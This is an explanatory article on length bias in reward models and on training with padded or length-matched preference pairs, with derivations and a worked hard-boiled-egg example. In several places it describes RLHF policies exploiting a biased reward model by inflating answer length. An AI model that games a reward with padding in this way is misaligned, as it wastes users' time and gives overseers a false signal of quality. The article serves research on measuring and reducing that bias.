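# Padded and length-controlled training pairs against length bias in reward models

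## Why reward models come to pay for length

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward, that estimates how good the answer is. Developers train it on comparisons between answers, then use its scores to train a language model. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The scores stand in for what people want, but they also reflect whatever patterns the comparisons happen to contain, and length is one of the most familiar. A reward model has a length bias when it scores an answer higher for being longer even though the extra text adds nothing. Such text is called padding, and it can be filler, repetition or needless caveats. A language model trained on biased scores tends to write longer and longer answers, and this growth in average length is called length inflation.

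One remedy for length bias is to pad answers without changing their content and add them to the training comparisons, so that the reward model learns not to reward length by itself. The argument for using these padded pairs depends on how a reward model learns.

### From comparisons to scores

The raw material is the preference pair: two answers to one prompt, one with the label "chosen" and the other with the label "rejected". The labels may come from paid annotators, from votes on a website or from another language model. To turn pairs into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison. It sets the probability that answer $y_1$ beats answer $y_2$ on prompt $x$ to

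$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)} + e^{R(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a gap of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts $R$ to make the loss $-\log \sigma(R(x,y^+) - R(x,y^-))$ as small as possible on average, with $y^+$ the chosen answer and $y^-$ the rejected one. The loss has no term for the reason behind a choice. Any feature that tends to differ between chosen and rejected answers can lower it.

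The language model that developers train or select by means of these scores is the policy. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

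The second term, the KL penalty, grows as the policy $\pi$ drifts from its starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a variant that samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It commonly also uses a KL penalty.

Reward models also have two uses that need no reinforcement learning. In best-of-N selection, the policy generates N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, but a reward model often labels those pairs first. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) tests its reward models in both roles.

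Each of these methods passes on a length bias. In GRPO, the longest answers in a group score above the group's average, and best-of-N returns them more often. DPO raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, so, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out, it encourages verbosity whenever the chosen answers are systematically longer. The effect can be large even with recent models. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO doubled the average answer length of the open model Qwen3-8B from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

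### How length earns a positive weight

Suppose annotators choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs. A program that only counts tokens then predicts their choice 60% of the time, without any grasp of what the answers mean. The Bradley–Terry loss rewards this at once. Let the longer answer in each pair receive a bonus $w$ and let nothing else count. The average loss is

$$-0.6 \log \sigma(w) - 0.4 \log \sigma(-w).$$

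The average loss is 0.693 with no length bonus. It falls as soon as $w$ rises above zero and reaches its minimum, 0.673, where $\sigma(w) = 0.6$, or $w = \ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. A real reward model also has other features, and the weight it gives length depends on how much of the preference data they leave unexplained. If longer answers won only because they contained more correct information, and the reward model could detect that information perfectly, the length bonus would shrink to zero, but correctness is much harder to judge than length.

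The 60% figure is realistic. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how often the longer answer was labeled better in three datasets. WebGPT contains long-form answers to open questions, labeled by people. Stack contains technical answers from StackExchange sites, with labels derived from upvotes. RLCD is a synthetic dataset in which a language model was instructed to write a better and a worse reply. Always picking the longer answer gave 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% accuracy respectively. Reward models that the team trained on the same data reached 61.5%, 70% and 80%, so the seven-billion-parameter model for WebGPT was less than six points more accurate than choosing by length alone.

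Datasets differ in how strongly they favour longer answers. In the one that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, chosen answers average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and length hardly helps to tell them apart. But even a small skew can grow in training. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work by Eisenstein and colleagues in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight lean towards length in the preference data. This can happen because a policy under training isn't limited to the answer lengths in the dataset and can keep writing for as long as more text brings more reward.

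Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) gave an early causal account in *Loose lips sink ships*. They treat length as a confounder, a nuisance variable correlated with the features that make an answer good. The two may share a cause, or annotators may favour longer text when they label the data. Either way, the reward model learns length as a shortcut. Good test accuracy does not expose the shortcut, because the held-out pairs come from the same source as the training data and have the same skew. It becomes a problem when PPO moves the policy's answers away from anything in the training data. When the team scored 4,000 answers with an ordinary reward model, reward rose strongly with length.

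*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. Of the twelve text features measured, length was the most strongly associated with the ratings. Among responses to the same prompt, a response one standard deviation longer was rated 5.56 points higher on average on a 100-point scale, after adjustment for the other features and for which model had written it. Raters also perceived longer responses as more factual. Part of this preference may be a shortcut, as Wang and colleagues suggest that people who find a complex answer hard to evaluate take its length as a sign of thoroughness. But part of it seems to reflect a real wish for longer answers. In their written comments, 24% of the participants asked at least once for a longer or more detailed answer, and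 7% for a shorter one. The median response was only 57 words, so many of the requests for more were probably reasonable.

### The 2023 diagnosis

Singhal and colleagues then asked how much of RLHF's improvement comes from longer answers. They first sampled eight answers to each prompt and correlated reward with length within each set. The average correlation was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

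A correlation of that size could still be harmless if PPO also improved answers in other ways. To check, they sorted answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the reward before and after PPO within each bin. On WebGPT, reward rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, or 2% of the total gain. The share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The Stack figure is harder to interpret because answers there were already close to the maximum length before training and had little room to grow.

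Their most striking test replaced the learned reward model with a formula that scores an answer only by how near its length comes to a target $L$:

$$R^{*}(y) = 1 - \left| \frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1 \right|.$$

They set $L$ above the average length of the starting model's answers and ran PPO as usual. Simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, then compared the trained model's outputs with those of the starting model.

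| Dataset | Correlation of reward with length | Share of reward gain left at similar length | Win rate, ordinary PPO | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 0.55 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 0.67 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The simulated annotators may have a length bias of their own, but a control in the same experiment suggests that they don't merely count words. On WebGPT, taking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced longer text than length-only PPO did (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of comparisons. Dropping the KL penalty from length-only PPO also made answers longer and results worse. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty, by keeping the policy away from repetitive text, leads it to fill the extra space with description. It is safer to conclude that whatever the reward models had learned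 beyond length added almost nothing to the final win rate.

To trace where the bias enters during training, the team also tracked the reward model's confidence on each training pair over several passes through the data. They measured confidence as the reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. It stayed near zero for most pairs, so the reward model learned little from them. The confident predictions correlated closely with length, and when the model was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer answer higher. The model may therefore learn mostly from a fairly small set of easy pairs in which length predicts the label. That would help explain why balancing the lengths in the data did not always remove the correlation between reward and length.

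Reward models don't inevitably favor length. The same authors trained one on pairs about harmlessness and found a correlation of around −0.3 between length and reward, as one might expect when a brief refusal is often the safest reply. The main experiments are also dated, since they used reward models built on the original seven-billion-parameter Llama. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that an older DeBERTa-based reward model still rewards verbosity, whereas state-of-the-art ones can overcorrect and penalize it.

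### Verbosity in current chatbots

Chatbots remain wordy. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) wrote 304 prompts that need only a very short answer: simple factual questions, requests for a single line of code, and messages so vague that the model should ask what the user means. For each prompt, they set a shortest sufficient answer and counted how many characters a model wrote beyond it. Asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5-Turbo replied with one word, while DeepSeek-V3.2 added Jupiter's diameter, mass and composition, the Great Red Spot and a closing summary.

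Of 76 models, GPT-3.5-Turbo (2023) was the most concise, with a typical excess of 23 characters. The excess was 87 characters for GPT-5.2, 97 for Claude Opus 4.5, 226 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1,427 for GLM-4.5. Newer models were slightly wordier, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21, so date accounts for about 4% of the variation. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites a steeper trend estimated by the research group Epoch AI, in which the average output of models without a separate reasoning mode grows by a factor of about 2.2 a year on benchmark questions. That estimate covers all output, useful or not, while Borisov and colleagues used prompts that isolate the excess.

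Later models still write more than needed on harder tasks. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 413 legal research questions to thirteen models released between February and June 2026. The attorneys' reference answers averaged 536 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,320. Only GPT-5.4-mini wrote less than the attorneys. The authors read answers from their small public sample and found that most of the additional text was section headings, explanations of undisputed legal elements, and background that the question did not require.

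These benchmarks measure the finished product, so they don't show how much of the extra length comes from reward models. Supervised examples and a developer's choices about house style also affect length.

### Warranted length and padding

The legal benchmark also shows why a blanket preference for brevity would be a mistake. Across the thirteen models, those that wrote longer answers tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of about 0.7), and the one model that wrote less than the attorneys was the least accurate. Drozdov and colleagues attribute the pattern to underlying capability, since GPT-5.5 came second in accuracy with only about 990 words per answer. Even so, length would help a reward model trained only on such answers and their grades to predict the grades, so giving it a positive weight would be statistically justified.

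Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split the quality of an answer into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers matters such as correctness and consistency and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information the answer carries, which they estimate by its conditional entropy. They used GPT-4 as the judge and found that it favored longer answers mainly when they carried more information. An answer pasted three times in a row, which tripled its length but added no information, lost to the original more often than not. Answers stuffed with broad, unrelated detail also lost. Answers written to be more comprehensive won, and answers written to be concise lost.

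That result does not carry over automatically to reward models. GPT-4 was a large general-purpose model, and threefold repetition is about the crudest padding there is. A smaller network trained on skewed pairs may well reward a polite preamble or a redundant summary. But the distinction clarifies what the remedies should aim for. *One Bias After Another* defines the goal as no length-driven differences in reward when correctness is held fixed, and expressly rejects neutrality towards length in general. For padding, the condition has to be stricter. All of the content must stay the same while the length changes, because two correct solutions to a mathematics problem can differ in how much they explain, and a student may have good reason to want the fuller one. Ordinary preference pairs almost never meet that condition, because two answers written independently differ in both length and content.

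## Lengthening an answer while keeping its content fixed

Developers make a content-fixed edit by rewriting an existing answer to change its length but keep its meaning. They can pad the answer or cut the padding out again. Another language model usually does the rewriting, because training takes hundreds or thousands of examples, and the remedy can work only as well as that model preserves the content.

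### The edits

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, list five kinds of edit that keep an answer's content fixed, plus mixtures of them. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, apply the edits to answers from a large public collection of preference pairs. One of their samples, a 49-word reply about the singer Billy Joel, illustrates how each edit works.

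Filler is wording that keeps the text flowing but carries no information, such as "It is important to note that". Deleting it restores the original answer, so it is close to pure padding. However, it can express an attitude. In the Billy Joel sample, GPT-4o-mini wrote that it was "fascinating to think" how long he had been active, which makes the reply warmer without adding information about him.

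Redundant phrases lengthen an answer within its existing sentences. Kim and colleagues give the example "We are currently in the present moment", and in the sample "since the 1970s" became "since the decade of the 1970s". This is close to pure padding, since it preserves the facts, their order and most of the tone.

A restated sentence repeats a whole claim in new words. For example, "Meeting her dog was a pleasant moment" restates an earlier sentence about a woman who was happy to see her dog. The addition is padding only if it follows from what the answer already said, and a rewriter can easily add a new claim by mistake. One original reply called Joel's albums some of the best-selling solo albums ever released, and the restated version added that this showed his "enduring popularity and influence". High sales arguably imply popularity, but influence is a new claim.

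That catalogue doesn't include needless caveats. The closest controlled example comes from *One Bias After Another*, which puts "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an otherwise unchanged answer. The paper doesn't treat this hedge as empty, however. It holds that a good reward model should score a hedged wrong answer at least as high as a confident wrong one, because the hedge tells the reader how far to trust the answer. Other caveats, such as "unless you take blood thinners", change the claim itself. The instructions for model judges in *Jagged Judges* (2026) define caveats as qualifications of the position argued and give "with the exception of" as an example. A caveat therefore counts as padding only when it leaves both the claim and the stated confidence unchanged, as "There is always more to learn about this topic" does.

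Even an empty caveat makes an answer sound more cautious, and a reward model can respond to caution separately from length. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) counts hedge words as well as tokens in its training pairs. In one control training set, the chosen answers were longer and more hedged than the rejected ones. After training on that set, the reward model's preferences had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the difference in hedging, against 0.07 for the base model. Padded pairs that always add caveats to the rejected answer could have the opposite effect and train a reward model to penalize caution. Counting hedge words on both sides is an easy way to spot the problem.

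Looser paraphrase spreads the same meaning over more words, often by splitting sentences. "The committee rejected the plan" might become "The plan went before the committee. The committee decided to reject it." This changes style as well as length, because the rewriter may change any word. It also doesn't reliably lengthen the text. The paraphrase of the Billy Joel reply was 42 words, seven fewer than the original, and it omitted "ever released", which slightly weakened the claim about his sales.

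Changing the format, such as turning prose into bullet points or academic language into chat, alters style the most. In the sample, the bulleted version opens with "You're spot on!" and says that Joel "kicked off" his career in the 1970s. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, test for a bias toward lists separately from length bias. If a padded answer is also a list, a researcher can't tell from the reward which change mattered. Filler, redundant phrases and faithful restatement are therefore safer choices.

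### Setting and checking the length

The loosest way to set the length is to ask for a longer answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to make a response longer but change nothing else, and gave no target length. *One Bias After Another* asked for solutions to school mathematics problems to be made at least two to three times as long, and the average rose from 171 words to 477. But the prompt also asked for more explanation and additional context, so only the final answer to each problem stayed fixed. This method suits an experiment on whether verbosity affects a reward model's ability to prefer correct answers, but it doesn't produce padding.

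Kim and colleagues instead take the target length from the other answer in the pair. They began with about 699,000 preference pairs and kept those in which the preferred answer was clearly longer, leaving out the most extreme differences. From the remaining 225,358 they drew 50,000 at random. GPT-4o-mini then compressed the longer answer and padded the shorter one, each towards the other's length, while keeping the content fixed. This produced about 474,000 edits, or between nine and ten per pair. If the reward model reverses its choice after such an edit, a change called a preference flip, length probably drove the original choice.

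Kim and colleagues give their rewriter the existing answer and instruct it to preserve the core meaning. They point out that adding a length instruction to the user's question is not equivalent, because asking "What is an apple?" and then asking again for an answer in five words produces a new answer, probably with different content.

Two answers count as equally long if their token counts fall in the same bin, out of five. The bin boundaries are quantiles of the lengths in the data, and a program can check any edit against them.

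| Bin | Tokens | Longest answer relative to shortest |
|---|---|---|
| Very short | 1–41 | 41 times |
| Short | 41–98 | 2.4 times |
| Medium | 98–204 | 2.1 times |
| Long | 204–377 | 1.8 times |
| Very long | 377–5,220 | 13.8 times |

The last column shows how loose the match can be. Suppose one answer in a pair has 300 tokens and the other has 110. Compressing the longer answer to 200 tokens puts both in the medium bin, so the procedure treats their lengths as equal, although one is still 80% longer. Yet answers of 203 and 205 tokens count as different lengths. The top bin matters less than its width suggests, because only about 5.6% of the answers exceed 512 tokens.

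Kim and colleagues chose wide bins so that a difference of a few tokens would not count as a real difference in verbosity. Wide bins are sensible for finding pairs of clearly unequal length, but they work less well for judging two answers equal in length, since a reward model with a length bias can still respond to the remaining difference. A tolerance of, say, 10% around the other answer's token count would be stricter, though more rewrites would miss the target and need another attempt.

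### The rewrite of a rewrite

An edit of exactly the right length can still mislead, because the rewriter also corrects spelling, tidies grammar and smooths the tone, often without being told to. If a forum user wrote the original in a hurry and GPT-4o wrote the padded version, a higher reward for the padded version may have little to do with length.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting twice. They want to know how much the reward would change, on average, if an answer became longer and nothing else about it changed. For a short answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the obvious estimate compares the lengthened version $y_L$ with the original:

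$$R(x, y_L) - R(x, y).$$

RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, asks the rewriter to shorten $y_L$ again. It then compares the two machine-written texts and leaves the original out:

$$R(x, y_L) - R(x, y_{LS}).$$

If an answer starts out long, the rewriter shortens it and then lengthens the result, reversing the order used for short answers. The estimated effect of length is the average score difference between the two rewrites across many answers. Changes the rewriter makes to every text, such as fixing typos, appear in both rewrites and cancel out.

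The clearest demonstration uses a feature that should not matter, whether a film review begins with a vowel. Reber and colleagues added typos to the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Rewriting the clean text to begin with a vowel again left the score at −5.6. The vowel therefore had no effect, although comparing only the original and the first rewrite would have suggested that it lowered the score by two points.

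The correction can even reverse the sign of a result about length. One sample is an answer of about 70 words on why shaking one's limbs after a stretch feels good. GPT-4o lengthened it to about 117 words and then shortened that version to 56.

| Version | Reward | Difference from the lengthened version |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.113 | 0.013 lower |
| Lengthened | 0.127 | – |
| Shortened again | 0.138 | 0.011 higher |

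The extra length seems to earn reward when the lengthened answer is compared with the original, but it loses reward when the comparison is with the re-shortened text. Part of the difference may come from a garbled clause about opposing muscles in the original, which GPT-4o fixed in the first rewrite and kept fixed in the second. This is only one answer, and the method relies on averages.

Reber and colleagues ran a broader test on a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, a task in which length should hardly matter. They resampled the reviews to make length correlate more and more strongly with positive sentiment. As the correlation grew, the single-rewrite estimate of length's effect fell further below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero. Both rounds of rewriting cost roughly $60 for 25,000 reviews.

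RATE assumes that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of length. The first assumption is doubtful for length. The easiest way to make a text longer is to add something to it, so the rewriter seems likely to add facts when lengthening and remove them when shortening. RATE's estimate of the effect of length would then include the value of those facts. A fact that is added during lengthening and survives the shortening doesn't bias the estimate, because both texts contain it. In one sample, a note that solid-state drives come in smaller sizes gained the remark that they are ideal for compact devices, and the remark was still there after GPT-4o shortened the text.

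Rewriting can change the meaning in other ways too. The original answer about stretching gave "stretch reflex" as the name for the urge to shake one's limbs, but the re-shortened version called the reflex the cause of that urge. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for the quality of rewrites, and they judge the rewrites by reading them.

RATE is a measurement method, but a developer could also train on its pairs of machine-written texts. Bharadwaj and colleagues use it only to measure bias. Each of their own training pairs contains an original chosen answer and a single GPT-4o rewrite of the rejected one, so only the rejected answers show signs of GPT-4o's rewriting. A reward model could therefore reduce its loss partly by learning to recognise those signs.

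### How fixed the content really is

Lengthening an answer can change its content even when the instruction is to change nothing else. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate their length edit with a ten-word answer: "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." The 41-word version specifies aerobic exercise such as jogging or cycling, recommends at least 30 minutes daily, attributes the gain in muscle to resistance training and mentions the hormone cortisol. It also says that people "may" see these benefits, while the original says that exercise brings them. It replaces plain words with jargon such as "muscular fortification", although jargon is one of the other biases in the same study. A reader who wants to start exercising could reasonably prefer the longer version for the 30-minute recommendation alone.

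The human ratings in the same study are weak evidence that the longer versions contained something worth having. For 100 questions, three people each compared a longer and a shorter version of an answer, and the majority preferred the longer one about a third of the time. If the added text contributed nothing, raters should rarely have preferred the longer version. But some raters may have a length bias themselves, and they agreed less about length than about any of the other four features in the study.

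Kim and colleagues tried to catch such failures with a semantic filter, a small network that estimates the probability that two answers mean the same. Its training examples of changed meaning came from about 471,000 length-fixed edits, which change an answer's content but keep its length roughly the same. One of them changed Billy Joel's fourth studio album to his fifth. They ran the filter on the full set of about 945,000 edited pairs, and it removed fewer than 1%. Among the content-fixed edits, it removed no more than about 2,000 of 474,000.

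That sounds like a very good rewriter, but the figure is hard to trust because of how the filter was trained. The filter was supposed to learn the difference between preserving content and adding to it, but its training labels came from the type of edit requested, regardless of what GPT-4o-mini wrote. Every content-fixed edit was labeled "same meaning", even if it added facts. In the Billy Joel samples, the restated version mentions his "enduring popularity and influence" and belongs to the same-meaning group, while a length-fixed edit of the same reply mentions his "enduring influence and popularity" and belongs to the different-meaning group.

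The filter could also have used length as an easier cue than meaning. Content-fixed edits differ in length from their originals by design, while length-fixed edits don't, so a network could sort most of the pairs correctly by comparing lengths alone. The reward model takes much the same shortcut. Whether the filter relied on length is unknown, but nothing in its training would have discouraged it.

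Two further choices weaken the check. Kim and colleagues trained the filter on 95% of the pairs it later judged, so it had already seen their labels. They also cut each input, consisting of the prompt and both answers, to 512 tokens. If both answers are 300 tokens long, this removes some of the text, which may include an added fact.

The low removal rate is weak evidence that GPT-4o-mini followed its instructions, because it mainly shows that the filter agreed with labels it had learned. GPT-4o-mini may well have followed its instructions most of the time, and human readers could find out by checking a few hundred random pairs. A filter could also be trained on independently labelled examples in which length does not predict the label, with paraphrases of very different lengths labelled as the same and small factual changes labelled as different.

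### A worked example

Such a check is easiest to do one fact at a time. Suppose a user asks how to store hard-boiled eggs and receives this three-sentence answer of 44 words:

> Hard-boiled eggs keep for up to one week in the refrigerator. They should go in within two hours of cooking, because bacteria grow quickly at room temperature. The shells should stay on until you are ready to eat the eggs, since peeled eggs dry out.

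A faithful padded version, at 101 words, uses filler, redundant phrases and a closing restatement:

> Here is what you need to know about storing hard-boiled eggs. Hard-boiled eggs keep for up to one week, or seven days, in the refrigerator. It is important to note that you should put them in the fridge within two hours of cooking, because bacteria grow quickly at room temperature. In addition, leave the shells on until you are ready to eat them, since peeled eggs dry out and lose their moisture. To sum up, chill the eggs within two hours of cooking them, keep them in the refrigerator with their shells on, and eat them before one week has passed.

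Another padded version has 99 words and looks much the same at a glance, but it is leaky:

> Here is what you need to know about storing hard-boiled eggs. They generally keep for up to one week in the refrigerator, although this can depend on how fresh they were to begin with. It is important to put them in the fridge within two hours of cooking, because bacteria such as salmonella grow quickly at room temperature. You should also leave the shells on until you are ready to eat them, since peeled eggs dry out and absorb smells from other food. As always, if an egg smells or looks unusual, it is safest to throw it away.

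A shortened version needs only 22 words:

> Refrigerate hard-boiled eggs within two hours of cooking and eat them within a week. Keep the shells on so they stay moist.

The check tests whether each version contains all five claims from the original, and then whether it adds any new ones.

| Claim in the original | Faithful padding | Leaky padding | Shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs keep for up to a week in the refrigerator | Present, repeated | Weaker: "generally", and depends on freshness | Present |
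| Refrigerate within two hours of cooking | Present, repeated | Present | Present |
| Bacteria grow quickly at room temperature | Present | Present, names salmonella | Missing |
| Leave the shells on until eating | Present, repeated | Present | Present |
| Peeled eggs dry out | Present, repeated | Present, adds absorbed smells | Present, implied |
| New claims | None | Freshness, salmonella, smells, when to discard | None |

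A length check cannot distinguish the two padded versions. At about four tokens to every three words, both fall into Kim and colleagues' medium bin, while the original is short and the shortened version very short. Most of the leaky version would also pass a check that only covers whether the original claims are still there. Its main fault is added claims, which show up only when someone looks for each of its claims in the original. Shortened answers risk losing claims instead, and this one has lost the reason for the two-hour limit. Adding the four words "before bacteria can multiply" after "cooking" restores it.

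If a reward model scores the leaky version above the original, it may be responding to the useful advice on when to throw an egg away. Training it to score the two equally, on the assumption that only length has changed, would teach it to undervalue such advice.

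## Labels, loss and the number of padded pairs

A developer must label a padded copy before training on it. The copy can be labeled worse than the original, labeled a tie with it, or substituted for one of the answers in an existing comparison. The label matters as much as the edit because it determines whether training lowers the reward for length and whether that reward ever stops falling.

### Four ways to label an edited pair

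The simplest label marks the original as chosen and its padded copy as rejected. The faithful padded version of the hard-boiled egg answer grew from 44 words to 101 without changing a claim, so the reward model can reduce its loss on that pair only by scoring the padding lower, whether it detects the padding by its length, its stock phrases or the rewriter's style. The model learns nothing from the pair about which facts belong in an answer. This labeling also assumes that padding makes an answer worse. That is reasonable when the extra words waste a reader's time, but the label may be wrong if the rewriter adds a useful fact.

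A tie asserts less: that the two versions deserve the same reward. The Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for a tie, so a developer can count one as half a win for each side. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, do this in Crome, a Google DeepMind method for training reward models. Their loss for a tied pair is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

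where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two rewards. It is smallest when $\Delta$ is zero. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, get the same effect on average by picking the winner of each tie at random, so they can keep the usual loss. Another option is a statistical model that gives ties a probability of their own. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) uses two such models, from 1967 and 1970, in which a tie is most likely when the rewards are close. Tied answers need not be edits of each other, and *RRM* (2024) also puts tie labels on pairs that include answers to other prompts.

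Bharadwaj and colleagues pad only the rejected answer. Suppose annotators preferred the egg answer to a reply that only said to refrigerate the eggs. The rewriter pads the weaker reply and the label stays the same, so the pair still contains a human judgment about content. The label can also stay correct despite some leakage, because an added fact would have to close the whole gap in quality between the two answers to make it wrong.

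Kim and colleagues change the label after a preference flip. Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer, A, to a shorter one, B. The rewriter compresses A into A′, which is about as long as B. If the reward model prefers B to A′, they add the pair to the training data with B as the chosen answer. The two answers have similar lengths, so the pair is meant to teach the reward model about content.

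### How the labels change the weight on length

A very simple reward model shows how these labels differ. Let the reward be

$$r = a\,q + w\,\ell,$$

where $q$ is the quality of the answer as far as the model can detect it, $\ell$ is its length in some convenient unit (say, 100 tokens), and $a$ and $w$ are the weights that training adjusts. Write $\Delta q$ and $\Delta \ell$ for the chosen answer's quality and length minus those of the rejected answer. The chosen answer then leads by $m = a\,\Delta q + w\,\Delta \ell$, and the derivatives of the Bradley–Terry loss, $-\log \sigma(m)$, are

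$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = -\sigma(-m)\,\Delta q, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = -\sigma(-m)\,\Delta \ell.$$

Training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the probability that the model currently assigns to the wrong answer, so a pair that it already ranks correctly with high confidence has little influence. When the two answers have the same content, $\Delta q$ is zero and the pair changes only $w$.

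When an original is preferred to a copy one unit longer, $\Delta \ell = -1$ and the derivative of the loss with respect to $w$ is $\sigma(w)$. This is always positive, so training on the pair keeps lowering $w$, even long after the model has begun to penalise length. The derivative does shrink as $w$ falls, from 0.60 at $w = 0.405$ to 0.50 at $w = 0$ and 0.12 at $w = -2$.

For a tie, the derivative is $\sigma(w) - \tfrac{1}{2}$, or $\tfrac{1}{2}\tanh(w/2)$. The effect is easier to see with random labels. At $w = 0.405$, a label favouring the longer copy pushes $w$ up with a strength of only 0.40, because the model already gives that result a probability of 0.60. A label favouring the shorter copy pushes $w$ down with a strength of 0.60, so the average is a downward push of 0.10. At $w = 0$ the two pushes cancel, and below zero the average push is upward, so ties can also correct a reward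 model that has learned to penalise length.

A companion post to the paper by Moya and colleagues, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, lists this among the advantages of ties over strict preferences against a superficial feature. It first argues that ties can also shrink the weight on features that nobody can name or measure, an advantage that matters less for length. The post acknowledges that strict preferences correct more per example, especially when the weight is already small. In the linear model, they push the weight down six times as hard as ties do at $w = 0.405$, but only about twice as hard at $w = 3$.

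A hinge loss gives strict preferences a stopping point. Kim and colleagues use

$$\max\big(0,\; 0.5 - (r^+ - r^-)\big),$$

where $r^+$ is the reward of the chosen answer and $r^-$ that of the rejected one. The loss pushes at full strength until the chosen answer leads by 0.5, and then not at all. On a strict padded pair with one unit of extra length, it would stop at $w = -0.5$. That still penalises length, but the penalty can't grow indefinitely.

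Pairs of the kind that Bharadwaj and colleagues use change both weights. Suppose the difference in quality puts the chosen answer two points ahead, and padding makes the rejected answer one unit longer than the chosen one. At $w = 0.405$ the lead falls to about 1.6, and the push on $w$ is only 0.17. Such a pair therefore corrects length bias most when the answers are close in quality. If the rejected answer is still shorter than the chosen one after padding, training on the pair increases the reward for length. Bharadwaj and colleagues set no target length, so some of their pairs may have had this effect.

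| Training pair | Direct effect on $a$ (quality) | Direct effect on $w$ (length) |
|---|---|---|
| Original beats padded copy | None | Falls without limit |
| Original ties with padded copy | None | Moves towards zero |
| Chosen answer beats padded rejected answer | Rises | Falls if the padded answer is the longer one |
| B beats A′, at similar length | Rises if B is better | Little or none |
| Original beats a worse answer of the same length | Rises | Little or none |

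### How many pairs to add

The number of padded pairs matters too. The earlier example, in which annotators chose the longer answer 60% of the time, can serve as a toy model: 1,000 natural pairs whose answers differ by one unit of length, with 600 wins for the longer answer and no quality feature. The best weight on length is then

$$w = \ln\frac{\text{wins for the longer answer}}{\text{wins for the shorter answer}} = \ln\frac{600}{400} = 0.405.$$

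Each strict padded pair adds one win for the shorter answer, and each tie adds half a win to both sides.

| Pairs added to the 1,000 | Longer wins | Shorter wins | $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 400 | 0.405 |
| 200 strict | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| 500 strict | 600 | 900 | −0.405 |
| 500 ties | 850 | 650 | 0.268 |
| 2,000 ties | 1,600 | 1,400 | 0.134 |

Strict pairs work quickly, but their number has to be right. Two hundred remove the bias, while 500 create an equally large bias in the opposite direction. The right number is how many more times longer answers win than shorter ones, which varies between datasets. By this rule, the skews that Singhal and colleagues measured would require about 114 strict pairs per 1,000 on WebGPT and 262 on RLCD.

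Padded pairs labeled as ties can't push the length weight below zero, but they don't bring it all the way to zero either. Even with 2,000 ties, a third of the original weight remains, because the natural pairs keep pushing it back up. Heavier padding makes each tie more effective. If the responses in each tie differ by two units of length instead of one, 500 ties reduce the weight as much as 2,000 did.

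Moya and colleagues derive a general version of this result. When the differences in reward are small, the share of the weight that remains is at most

$$\frac{\alpha \lambda_0}{\alpha \lambda_0 + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2}.$$

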